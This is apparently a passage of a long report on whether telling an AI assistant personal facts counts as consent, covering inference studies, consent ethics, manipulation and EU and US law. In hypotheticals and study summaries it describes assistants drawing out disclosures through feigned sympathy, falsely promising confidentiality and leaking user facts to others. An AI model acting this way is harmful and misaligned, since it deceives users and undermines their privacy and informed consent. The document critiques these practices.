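The instruction nearly stopped the first three models from naming the fact, but they still asked for things like low-sodium meals. The risk from a single email is lower than these figures, because one revealing reply in five was enough to count. A busy hotel clerk is also less likely to look for a diagnosis than a model with three guesses. Still, the test shows that an assistant can reveal to someone else what a user told it, even without stating it.

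**Guesses from real histories.** In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (May 2026), Zaman and Garimella tested how well a model could infer personal facts from the chat histories of 1,057 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, the same group as in the September audit. They removed messages in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, then guessed each user's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages. The success rates below are derived from the paper's results for each group.

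| Attribute | Correct guesses | Always choosing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 76% | 66% |
| Age group | 52% | 40% |

The result for country is the strongest, partly because many Brazilians wrote in Portuguese. The result for gender is only ten points better than calling everyone a man. The model relied heavily on stereotypes, such as associating technical questions with men and fluent English with Americans. It correctly identified only half of the women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. People who don't fit these stereotypes keep more privacy but may receive advice or advertisements meant for someone else.

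In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes, including social, economic and clinical details, from a single conversation about mental health. This was the most extreme case in the paper, so it doesn't show how much a typical conversation reveals.

Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their chat histories. The participants rated 215 inferences and were more often curious than upset, although most found at least one that made them uncomfortable. Some of these uncomfortable inferences were wrong or distorted. Others were accurate, but participants did not want the system to have that information or thought it was inappropriate for the system to infer it. The participants were probably less concerned about privacy than most people,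 since they were willing to upload their histories, but they were still markedly less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the provider using them.

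## Whether telling an assistant something is consent

Nobody forced the man who could not sleep to mention the wine. He is an adult, and he typed the message and sent it. A provider could argue that he therefore agreed to its knowing about his drinking, and even to whatever it does with the information afterwards. The argument has four steps:

1. The user could have stayed silent.
2. The user chose to tell.
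3. Choosing to tell permits the listener to know.
4. Permission to know covers later uses.

A man who tells an assistant about his drinking consents to a reply that takes it into account, and to little else. Users can usually keep quiet and usually decide what to type, and a person who tells someone a fact can hardly complain that the listener knows it. But people constantly let others know things without letting them use the information as they please. If the assistant misled the user to get the fact, the disclosure doesn't show consent even to the assistant knowing it.

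### What consent does and requires

Consent makes it acceptable for someone to do what would otherwise wrong us. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, finds it remarkable that people can remove barriers for one another with just a nod. Solove, in *Murky Consent*, quotes Hurd's remark that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party". A guest and a trespasser may do the same things in a house, and the only difference is the owner's permission. Similarly, a provider's employee who reads about the man's drinking may be doing a routine job or prying, depending on what the man permitted.

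Philosophers have worked out the conditions for consent mostly in medicine. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) say that a patient gives informed consent by intentionally authorising a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. They distinguish authorising from merely going along. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has not given permission for it, and a patient who simply obeys a doctor may not have either. A person who authorises something lends someone else their own authority to do it and accepts some responsibility for the result, and they must understand that they are doing this.

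The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* discusses some further conditions. The person must have the capacity to make the decision. Consent also has a scope, because people agree to an act under a particular description. A man who lets a doctor touch his testicles to check for cancer has not agreed to be touched for any other reason. Finally, people who join a medical study may withdraw at any point, whatever they signed.

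Few everyday permissions need to meet all these conditions in full, because the standard for consent rises with the risk. A patient who sees the needle and holds out an arm has done enough to permit a blood test. It would be unreasonable to require the level of consent needed for surgery from someone who mentions a bad back while asking an assistant about office chairs. A fair test of whether telling an assistant something is consent should therefore be stricter only when the risk is greater.

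### Whether the user could have kept quiet

The man could have left out the wine. He would have gotten worse advice, but that doesn't make his choice to mention it involuntary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers define coercion roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are or should be. An assistant that can't give good advice without a fact isn't making such a threat. Refusing to discuss sleep until he explained his divorce would be closer to coercion, especially if he had paid for the assistant's help.

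People don't always choose to reveal what an assistant learns about them, though. The traveller who asked for fully cooked food, no alcohol and an aisle seat did not decide to reveal a pregnancy, because she didn't know that the requests together suggested one. The children and former partners who appear in ChatGPT's saved notes had no say. So even if telling an assistant something is consent, that consent doesn't cover conclusions the user never thought of, and a user can't give it on someone else's behalf.

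People also say more than they meant to. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 adults who had used companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and one said the apps' friendly manner made it easy to "overshare, especially by mistake". People who share something hastily still choose to share it, and they do the same with friends. But they can ask a friend to forget it, and they usually know who they are asking.

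### Who is listening

When the man writes about his drinking, he wants the reply to take it into account, so he permits the assistant to process what he wrote. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or an act of communication. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) favours communication, because it would be odd to say "I consented to the operation, but I didn't tell anyone". The man consents to this use on either view, since he wants the assistant to use the fact and shows this by sending it.

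With an assistant, it is harder to say who the listener is. A friend who is told a secret is the one who receives it, but an assistant's user addresses a character on a screen while a company receives the message. Many of the people Chiu and Foote interviewed trusted the companion and were wary of the company. One thought Replika safer than a human friend because there was "no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". The companion won't gossip, but the provider already has the conversation.

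Other interviewees knew that a company would receive what they told the assistant, and they decided what it could have. They talked freely about their feelings and relationships but gave false names, signed up with a spare email address or refused to send photos. One had studied the privacy rules before starting. This is good evidence that some people knowingly let a provider have personal information, but fifteen interviews can't show how many do.

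### Where the information may go next

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that permission to know something includes permission to use it later. If that were true, a patient who told her doctor she was pregnant would have no grounds to object when the doctor sold that information to a pram company.

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, offers an explanation of why she can object. The theory holds that every setting has norms about what information is appropriate to share there and where that information may then go. Under this theory, privacy means respecting those norms, so people can keep a privacy interest in something they have already told someone. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a doctor who may discuss a patient's symptoms with colleagues to reach a diagnosis, but may not give them the patient's name.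 Even *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, accepts that the theory can explain this continuing interest, and describes the theory as perhaps the dominant one among law and computer science scholars who work on privacy policy.

Researchers who use the theory describe a flow of information by five features: the type of information, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient and the terms on which it passes. Changing one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. The man gave an assistant health information about himself to get advice. If the provider passed it to a wine merchant, the type of information and the person it concerns would stay the same, but the sender, recipient and terms would change, and most people would see this as a betrayal.

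The theory is harder to apply to assistants because the norms for them are unsettled. A conversation about drinking resembles a visit to the doctor, but the same chat window also works as a search engine, and people have put up with advertisements beside their searches for years. If the norms came only from what companies usually do, a provider could make any use of the information acceptable by doing it for long enough. It is therefore useful to know what users consider appropriate.

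Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which an organisation received their ChatGPT conversations, and rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate this was. The researchers randomly varied the recipient, its location, the purpose, the content, whether anyone had asked or informed the user, and whether the conversations were anonymous and free of identifying details. The average rating was 37.6.

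| Change to the scenario | Effect on the rating | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody informed the user, instead of asking in advance | −4.15 | Yes |
| Someone informed the user, instead of asking in advance | −0.37 | No |
| Identifying details remained | −2.03 | Yes |
| Conversations were not anonymous | −1.36 | Yes |
| The purpose was personalised advertising, instead of improving users' experience with AI | −0.71 | No |
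| The recipient was a big technology company, instead of a hospital | +1.28 | No |

Tran and colleagues conclude that users care about procedures such as consent, and much less about who gets the data or why. The effects are small, however. For a hospital that wanted to improve users' experience with AI, the estimated rating was 41.4 with every safeguard in place. Removing all of them lowers it to

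$$41.4 - 4.2 - 2.0 - 1.4 = 33.8.$$

Both numbers are below the midpoint of the scale. The researchers also stress the value of being asked in advance, but participants rated being asked no better than being informed. The scenario's wording may explain this, because participants were told that the user had been asked for consent but not whether the user had agreed.

In every scenario the conversations went to an organisation for a further purpose, and none described a message that the assistant used only to answer the user. If people think their chats should stay where they are, all these transfers break the same norm and should all get low ratings. The lack of any difference between advertising and research would then fit contextual integrity, even though the theory says that recipient and purpose matter. The study therefore can't show whether users distinguish answering a question about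 diabetes from advertising to the person who asked it, but it does suggest that they have not come to accept wider sharing as normal.

### What users know

Consent also depends on knowing what one is agreeing to. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 US chatbot users for *From Awareness to Practice*, asking them to rate their agreement with statements from 1 to 5. The average was 2.30 for feeling well informed about how chatbots handle data, 2.38 for reviewing the privacy policy or terms, and 1.98 for confidence that chatbots handle personal data securely and responsibly. Seventy percent of participants were uncomfortable sharing medical information.

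These scores are low for a group that was probably better able than most to understand a privacy policy. The researchers recruited through social media, friends and colleagues, and more than four in five participants had a university degree. But the survey measured how informed people felt, and people can know more or less than they think. Factual questions, such as whether a provider trains its models on chats by default, would have measured knowledge directly.

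Participants in the vignette study tended to disagree that their conversations with chatbots would stay private (average agreement was 40 out of 100), and 82% considered such conversations sensitive. Even so, 47% had asked ChatGPT for health or wellness advice and 35% had discussed their finances.

Expecting a provider to do something with your messages is different from permitting it, although a provider could take that expectation as evidence that people know the risk and accept it. Someone who leaves a bicycle unlocked in a town full of thieves has taken a risk but has not given the bicycle away. A user who only suspects that "they probably do something with it" also can't compare the chance that an employee reads a message with the chance that it affects which advertisements appear.

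Faden and Beauchamp point out that informed consent doesn't always require disclosure, since a doctor who needs an operation may already understand it. A privacy lawyer could therefore give informed consent to a chatbot's terms without opening them. But posting a policy does not inform people who never read it. Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that clearer wording would help only so much, because relying on such policies for consent assumes that people can grasp every relevant fact when they agree.

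With an assistant, the timing makes this worse. The man would have accepted the terms when he opened his account, perhaps a year before he mentioned the wine. At that point he couldn't weigh the risk of the company knowing about his drinking, because he wasn't planning to mention it.

Users also doubt that they can take back what they have disclosed. One person told Chiu and Foote that deleting a chat was probably not permanent and that the provider surely kept a copy. In principle, a company can erase a disclosure on request, which a friend can't do. But erasing the record doesn't undo training that has already used it or recall an advertisement that has already been shown. Users therefore need to understand more before they disclose something when it will be harder to take back.

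### When warmth becomes manipulation

Even a user who knows all this may not choose freely. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. Lying and playing on someone's emotions are two ways to do this. Persuasion and coercion are open, because the target can see the reasons or the threat. A manipulated person doesn't notice the influence and could not easily discover it, and people who find out later tend to feel "played".

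By this definition, whether the kind remark about separation manipulated the man depends on why the assistant made it, which he could not tell from the remark itself. If the model had learned to be kind because people in distress prefer it, nobody was using kindness to get anything out of him. The remark would be manipulative if a business had written a system prompt telling the assistant to show sympathy so that users would reveal more. The researchers in the 502-person trial wrote prompts much like that.

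Most of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed knew that the sympathy was artificial, but knowing this doesn't help users much because they don't know whether someone is using it to get information. Diners know that a waiter's smile may have something to do with the tip, so they can allow for it. Users could do the same if they knew that an assistant's sympathy was meant to collect personal details.

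The definition may also be too narrow for companies. A provider that keeps whichever version of its assistant earns more could end up with a warmer one because lonely people tell it more. The definition wouldn't count this as manipulation, because nobody intended to exploit loneliness, but the users are no freer than if somebody had. A company that could easily find out how a design works, and profits from not looking, seems to deserve much of the blame that a deliberate manipulator would.

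Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that manipulation has reduced people's autonomy needs evidence. For disclosure, they would need to show whether people would still have shared the information if they had known the purpose. A man who tells a warm assistant that he drinks "a bottle a night" might have ticked the same answer on a blunt questionnaire. If so, the warmth didn't change his choice, even if using it to get information was wrong.

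In the 502-person trial, sympathetic chatbots obtained fewer facts than those that simply asked, which is some indirect evidence that warmth overrides people's choices less often than one might fear. But participants also saw less privacy risk in the sympathetic chatbots, so warmth may damage consent mainly by making people underestimate the risk, which they could do without feeling pushed.

### Interviewers and doctors

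Researchers who interview people have argued about similar tactics for two decades. Trainees learn to build rapport so that interviewees will open up. In *Rapport or Respect?*, Kara recounts that Jean Duncombe and Julie Jessop questioned whether it is ethical to fake friendship to gather data. Kara also gives the natural reply that people are friendly every day to get a loan or a prescription. But a lender knows what a charming applicant wants, whereas an interviewee may start to believe that the researcher is a friend.

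Interviewers can be quite deliberate about getting people to talk. *The Problem with Rapport in Interview-Based Studies* (Rao, 2026) describes a researcher who interviewed young men about unwanted sex with women. She spent the first ten to fifteen minutes assuring them of confidentiality, asking about their social lives and laughing at their jokes. Two other researchers sometimes interviewed "especially shy or recalcitrant" mothers a third time. These methods closely resemble the sympathy and promises of the reciprocal chatbots, and the way some chatbots keep asking.

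Rao doubts that more rapport reliably brings more honesty, since relationships can sour as well as deepen. One family let the sociologist Annette Lareau into their home for her research, then cut off contact after reading her book. People did lie less to the sympathetic chatbots, but each person had only one conversation with them. The family's reaction also shows that people can welcome a listener and still object when they see what the listener has made of their words.

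People interviewed for research have some protection when a friendly interviewer draws out personal information. They normally know they are taking part in a study, agree to its purpose before the interview starts and can withdraw. If an assistant uses warmth to collect facts for some purpose beyond answering, its user may never have agreed to that purpose.

Doctors also try to put patients at ease, partly so that they will admit to things like drinking. A patient who realised this would be unlikely to feel manipulated, because the doctor wants the information for the reason the patient supposes. The patient can rely on professional confidentiality rules, which Nissenbaum (2007) treats as concrete examples of the norms in her theory. Doctors also have a *fiduciary* duty, which requires them to act in the patient's interest.

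A doctor's obligations protect the patient whether or not the doctor sincerely cares. Many clinicians are mainly after money, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so doctors and companies don't differ simply in whether they care. An AI provider that accepted similar obligations, and kept to them, could make its assistant as warm as it liked. One that remains free to use people's answers for its own ends is more like a doctor who takes commission from a drug company.

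### The case for respecting the user's choice

Still, adults often trade privacy for help, and many know roughly what they are doing. Solove thinks that most consent in privacy law is a fiction, but accepts that some people want to exchange their data for discounts or free services. On this view, autonomy requires some freedom to make such choices, even unwise ones. Participants in the vignette study leaned towards giving chatbots access to their chat history in return for more personal replies (62.9 out of 100) or a premium subscription worth $200 a month (61.1).

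Confiding also does people good. One user Chiu and Foote interviewed took problems to Replika to avoid burdening anyone with them, and several worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it having too much information. Strict privacy rules that deleted those conversations would have taken away something these users valued.

Some philosophers also argue that consent requires only a fair opportunity to understand, so a patient who ignores a clear explanation and agrees to treatment has still consented. A user who skips the privacy policy could be in the same position. People may also reasonably prefer not to know the details, just as some patients ask their doctor not to explain them. If we dismiss a user's choice because they were lonely or didn't read the terms, we treat an adult as a child. We may also deprive people of a listener when they have few others.

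This is a good argument against stopping adults from confiding in assistants or treating every permission as void because nobody read the terms. It is a weaker defence of uses the user never considered. A fair opportunity to understand requires terms a person could realistically read and follow, and Solove argues that people could not possibly read all the privacy policies that apply to them.

More importantly, paternalism means overriding a choice that someone has made. The man chose to get advice about sleep and made no decision about advertising, so a provider doesn't override his choice by declining to treat his message as one. He can still make that decision, and the participants who were willing to trade their chat history were responding to an explicit offer. Respect for people's choices is therefore a reason to ask users whether their messages may be used for advertising.

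### Three disclosures and a fifteen-year-old

Suppose a woman asks an assistant for a week of dinners and adds, unprompted, that she has type 2 diabetes. The assistant suggests meals that suit her condition, and the provider uses the fact for nothing else. She has consented to this use, because she knew what she was disclosing, wanted the assistant to use it and got what she asked for. She may know little about how the provider's servers work, but she needs to know very little when the use is so close to her purpose. Her permission probably also covers remembering the diabetes when she asks for recipes the following week, but it doesn't cover mentioning it in an email to her employer.

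Now suppose the provider uses the same remark to show her advertisements for weight-loss drugs. Meta says it does not use conversations about health in this way, but a provider without such a rule might. She did not give permission for this by sending the message. A patient who holds out an arm to a nurse relies on a convention they both understand, but no comparable convention connects asking for recipes with being shown drug advertisements. The provider could reply that advertisements pay for the free service. A user might well accept that bargain, but she can do so only if she knows about it.

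A user who tells an assistant something personal to get recipes could separately permit its use for advertising. That permission might be broad, since American rules let people who give blood for one medical study authorise its use in future ones. A patient decides more freely about joining a study if the doctors will provide the medicine either way. Similarly, the user's permission would be more convincing if she could refuse the advertising and still get her recipes.

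In another case, an assistant writes "this stays between us", and a man then describes his eating disorder. But the provider stores the conversation, and its staff may read it. He has not validly consented even to the provider knowing about his disorder, because he agreed to share this only in confidence. Most ethicists think a lie about something that matters to the decision rules out informed consent, even for minor procedures that need no detailed explanation. Even if the provider showed no advertisements and deleted the chat a month later, it would still have obtained the information by deception.

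He might have told the assistant anyway, but the provider can't know this, and it shouldn't get the benefit of a doubt that its own assistant created. Deliberately writing the false promise into a system prompt is worse than the model producing it by mistake, but the difference matters little to his consent because he was equally misinformed. The provider would need to tell him the truth and let him decide again.

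A different difficulty arises when a lonely fifteen-year-old girl tells a companion app that she thinks she is gay and that her parents must not find out. Faden and Beauchamp describe a nineteen-year-old who donates a kidney to her twin sister after long discussion, in a state where the age for consenting to surgery is twenty-one. They consider her decision an autonomous authorisation even though it has no legal effect. A fifteen-year-old is much younger, but the example shows that a legal age limit doesn't determine what a particular person is able to decide.

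The girl understands what she is revealing and why it is dangerous, probably better than most adults would. She seems able to permit the app to know it and reply. Her loneliness does not invalidate that permission, just as illness does not prevent a patient from consenting to the only treatment that works. But consent requires more capacity when the stakes are higher. To let a company keep the fact for years, train models on it or use it in advertising, she would have to judge how that might affect her at twenty-five, and how much to trust a business she knows only through a character that is kind to her. Few fifteen-year-olds could do that well, so the provider should not treat her confiding in the app, or even tapping "I agree", as permission for those uses.

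She is also easier to manipulate. Susser and colleagues describe a 2017 report in an Australian newspaper that, according to internal documents, Facebook could work out from teenagers' activity when they felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements at them. A companion app would not have to infer these feelings, because she would tell it about them.

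## What the law counts as consent

The woman who mentioned her type 2 diabetes while asking for a week of dinner ideas wanted the assistant to use that fact in its reply. European law would not treat her message as consent to any other use, and on a strict reading it may not count as consent even to that one. But a provider can often rely on a legal ground other than consent, so it may never ask for hers. US federal law mostly lets a company use what she wrote if its privacy policy describes the use and the company has not misled her, though some states are stricter.

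### One diagnosis under the GDPR

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign that someone agrees to the processing of their personal data. The person must give it by a statement or a clear affirmative action. *Processing* includes almost anything a company can do with data, such as storing, analysing or sharing it. Suppose the provider wants to use the woman's diabetes to choose advertisements. Her message falls short on every part of the definition:

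- **Freely given.** She must be able to refuse without losing out, but nobody offered her a way to refuse.
- **Specific.** She must agree to a particular purpose, and asking for recipes is not agreeing to advertising.
- **Informed.** She must know at least who wants the data and what for.
- **Unambiguous.** "I have type 2 diabetes" is a fact about her health. It doesn't express a wish about what anyone may do with it.

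The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, interprets these terms in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). According to Global Compliance News' *EDPB publishes updated guidelines on consent under the GDPR* (2020), this version clarified that a website can't make access conditional on accepting non-essential cookies, and that scrolling or swiping doesn't count as consent. By the same reasoning, continuing a conversation can hardly count as consent to advertising.

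Article 7 also requires the company to be able to prove that the person consented, to keep the request for consent separate from other matters such as general terms of service, and to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. A stored transcript of the woman saying she was diabetic does not prove that she consented.

Because diabetes is health data, Article 9 also applies. It prohibits processing special-category data, with a short list of exceptions. The most relevant one here is explicit consent, which the EDPB's guidelines define as an express statement of consent. In one of their examples, an airline passenger asks for help boarding a plane. The airline needs information about her health to arrange the help, and it asks for her explicit consent even though she requested the service herself. By analogy, a provider should ask the woman before using information about her diabetes to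 plan her meals. "Please take my diabetes into account" comes closer to explicit consent than "I have diabetes", but she would still need to know who was receiving the information.

Another exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public", but a provider can't rely on it for a private chat. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that social network users make their data public only if they have clearly chosen, with full knowledge, to open it to an unlimited number of people. The woman sent her message to one recipient. The exception might apply if she posted a public link to the conversation.

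The same court ruled in 2022 that data can belong to a special category even if it reveals something sensitive only indirectly. The law may therefore protect the traveller whose requests hinted at a pregnancy if a provider infers the pregnancy without her explicit consent.

### Why a provider may never ask

Consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data under Article 6. Two others suit assistants well. A company can process data it needs to perform a *contract* with the user, such as the terms of service. It can also process data when doing so is necessary for its *legitimate interests* and the user's own interests do not outweigh them. Users can object to processing based on legitimate interests, but they have to know about it and act.

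| What the provider does with the diabetes | Ground it is likely to claim | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plans this week's meals | Contract | Article 9 has no exception for contracts |
| Remembers it for next week | Contract or legitimate interests | Article 9 has no general exception for either |
| Trains a model on the chat | Legitimate interests | Article 9 still applies, and the user may not know she can object |
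| Chooses advertisements | Consent | The consent must be explicit, separate and refusable |

In the Meta case, the Court of Justice also held that legitimate interests could not justify the company's personalised advertising without users' consent. But even for the meal plan, a provider needs both a ground under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9, so a contract alone does not allow it to process her diagnosis.

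The strict reading has the odd result of requiring a formal request for consent even for the meal plan, where the woman's permission was clearest and a request would protect her very little. A provider could meet this requirement with a checkbox at registration covering any health information a user might mention, but she would then agree before she knew what she would disclose. Asking for her consent to training or advertising after she mentions the diabetes would protect her more.

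### The decision against Replika's maker

Luka, the American company behind Replika, has made almost exactly the argument that sharing information amounts to consenting to its use. In March 2023 it told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that it did not collect special-category data, and that because users shared such data spontaneously, their explicit consent covered it. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (decision of 10 April 2025) records this argument. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because a company needs consent to process sensitive data only if it is processing it.

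The published decision neither accepts nor rejects Luka's claim. The Garante's emergency order of February 2023 had listed Article 9 among the possible breaches, but its formal allegations a year later left that article out. They concerned the state of the service on 2 February 2023, and the Garante upheld most of them:

- **Legal grounds.** Replika's privacy policy referred vaguely to contract, consent and other authorisation, without linking any of them to a particular use of data. It gave no ground at all for using data to develop the model.
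- **Transparency.** The policy was available only in English, did not say how long Luka kept data and could mislead users about whether their data went to the United States.
- **Age.** Luka said Replika was for adults but asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender. It had no way to block users who said they were children.

The Garante fined Luka €5 million, according to its May 2025 press release, *AI*. It also ordered Luka to correct its privacy policy and age checks within 30 days. Luka had introduced an age check by then, but a child could register with a false date of birth, later enter the real one, and keep using the app.

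Luka had told the Garante that it relied on a contract for the conversations and on legitimate interests for developing its model. To develop the model, it used snippets of conversation and users' reactions to them, after removing names and contact details and shuffling the snippets. The Garante did not decide whether these legal grounds were valid, and opened a separate investigation. It fined Luka for failing to identify its legal grounds, so the decision leaves open whether a companion app may process what users tell it without their consent.

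The decision also suggests that the rule on parental consent may not protect the fifteen-year-old who confided in a companion app, if that app bans children. Under Article 8, a company that relies on consent must get it from a parent if the child is under 16, though countries can lower this age to 13. The Garante found no breach of the rules on children's consent, because Luka did not offer Replika to children and so did not need a legal ground for processing their data. An app that bans children must still try to keep them out.

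The Garante's notice on the decision refers to a pending appeal. In a similar case, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 over ChatGPT, partly for training the model without an adequate legal ground. A notice that replaced the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) on its website confirms that the Court of Rome upheld OpenAI's appeal in March 2026. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the court ruled only that the Garante lacked jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged breaches.

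Jurisdiction may also matter in Luka's case. The regulator in the EU country where a company has its base normally takes the lead. OpenAI had set up an Irish company in February 2024, nine months before the fine. Luka claimed to have a base in the Netherlands, but the Garante found no evidence of one and concluded that it could act itself. To win on the same point, Luka would probably have to prove that the Dutch base existed.

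*Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a Cross-Border Data Forum opinion piece written the day after the OpenAI ruling, calls the OpenAI fine the only final enforcement decision from the period when generative AI reached the public. That overlooks the Replika fine, which concerned the same months. The article's argument that regulators have achieved more through pressure than through penalties is more convincing. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI had added a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training.

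### Proposed changes to the GDPR

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The amendments would narrow the definition of personal data and make it easier to train AI on such data, among other changes. The member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

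The member states would keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for *pseudonymisation*, which means replacing names and similar details so that nobody can identify a person without extra information. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* also reports that they want to simplify AI training. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) ("More AI training, less data protection"), companies could train on personal data without pseudonymising it if this was in their legitimate interest, and people would have a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

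None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people have ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies. His warning goes further than the member states' text, which would still let people object. But a right to object is little use to someone who doesn't know that a company is using their messages. For training, the change would mostly confirm what providers already do and make them less likely to ever ask for consent.

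### Manipulation and the AI Act

Another European law, the AI Act, restricts how an assistant can influence people. Article 5 has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. It also covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

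The ban applies if distorting people's behavior is either the aim or the effect of the system. It might cover a provider that never intended to exploit loneliness but kept the version of its assistant that did so. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation would not cover that case. The provider could, however, cite the word "purposefully" in its defense. Both bans also require significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it. A companion app that coaxed a teenager into revealing her sexuality and exposed it to her parents could well meet that test. An assistant that used sympathy to learn about someone's diabetes and then showed advertisements for glucose monitors probably would not.

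Article 50, with a starting date of August 2026, also requires providers to design assistants so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Most users of a chat app already know this. The article does not require the assistant to name the company that receives the messages, although the GDPR requires companies to provide that information separately.

### The same disclosure in the United States

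The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Its main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It would protect the woman's diagnosis in her doctor's files, but not normally in a message she typed into a consumer assistant.

Much of American privacy law instead uses an approach called *notice and choice*. A company posts a privacy policy, and people who keep using the service or fail to opt out count as having agreed. Solove traces the approach to the late 1990s, when companies began posting such policies voluntarily and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) encouraged them. In 1998 the FTC thought that people could easily exercise choice "by simply clicking a box". Under this approach, a provider whose policy mentions advertising can treat the woman's continued use of the assistant as agreement, an inference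 from silence that the GDPR does not allow.

The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, so the FTC can act when a company breaks its promises. In 2023 the online counselling service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with advertising companies despite promising to keep it private. An assistant that writes "this stays between us" also makes a claim about privacy. If reasonable users would believe it and it affects what they reveal, the FTC could treat it as deceptive. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, so a provider could be liable even if its model produced the promise by mistake.

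The FTC Act's ban on deception protects people from false statements more than from unwelcome uses of their data. A provider that accurately describes its advertising in a policy nobody reads has not obviously deceived anyone. Users can't sue under the Act themselves. According to Solove, few have sued for breach of contract over a privacy policy, and most of those who did failed. Legal scholars disagree about how often courts treat these policies as contracts.

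**State privacy laws.** California's definition of consent is close to the GDPR's. Accepting general terms of use does not count, and neither does agreement obtained through *dark patterns*, which are interfaces that substantially impair people's ability to choose. A chatbot that used affection or guilt to get someone to tap "Allow" might well fall under this rule. But if it used affection to get someone to reveal an illness, the rule would not apply, because the person would have disclosed information without agreeing to anything. California also lets companies use much personal information until the consumer objects, so the strict definition matters only for uses that require consent.

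Some states would give the woman more protection. Virginia and Colorado require consent before a company covered by their privacy laws processes a health diagnosis. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent to collect health data beyond what a company needs to provide the service the consumer requested. Washington's rule comes close to separating elicitation from extraction. The assistant could use the fact that she has diabetes to plan meals, but the company would need separate consent to collect more about her health for advertising.

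**Companion chatbots and children.** New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's followed in January 2026. Both require companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to tell users in certain circumstances that they are talking to an AI. California also requires reminders every three hours for users the company knows to be minors. Neither law sets a general limit on the personal questions a companion may ask.

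Children under 13 have stronger protection under the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). A company that directs its service to them, or knows that a user is under 13, needs a parent's consent to collect their personal information. *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum* (Elvy, 2024) cites another rule, which bars a company from making a child reveal more than is reasonably necessary to take part in an online activity. This is one of the few American rules that directly limit what a company may demand, and it applies even if a parent would have agreed to more. COPPA doesn't cover 15-year-olds. California requires a company to get their permission before selling their data, but they can give it without a parent.

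**The FTC's inquiry.** In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement with their companion chatbots, what they do with personal information from conversations and how they protect children. Their answers could provide internal evidence about incentives that is missing from their public statements. The FTC used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the inquiry can't by itself lead to a fine or a ruling on whether users consented. The FTC could still use what it learns to bring a separate case.

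### Whether a court can obtain the conversation

Courts can order the disclosure of most stored chats, but American law gives conversations with some professionals a protection called *privilege*. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that federal courts must protect confidential conversations between patients and licensed psychotherapists, because people would not speak openly in therapy otherwise. People may confide in an assistant for similar reasons, but the privilege doesn't cover those conversations because the assistant is not a licensed therapist.

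In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled in February 2026 that a defendant's exchanges with the assistant Claude about his case were not privileged. Claude is not a lawyer, and its provider's privacy policy allowed the company to collect what users wrote and disclose it to others, including the authorities. The defendant had accepted that policy by using the service. Users can therefore lose a legal protection through this kind of agreement, even though it is weak evidence of what they want.

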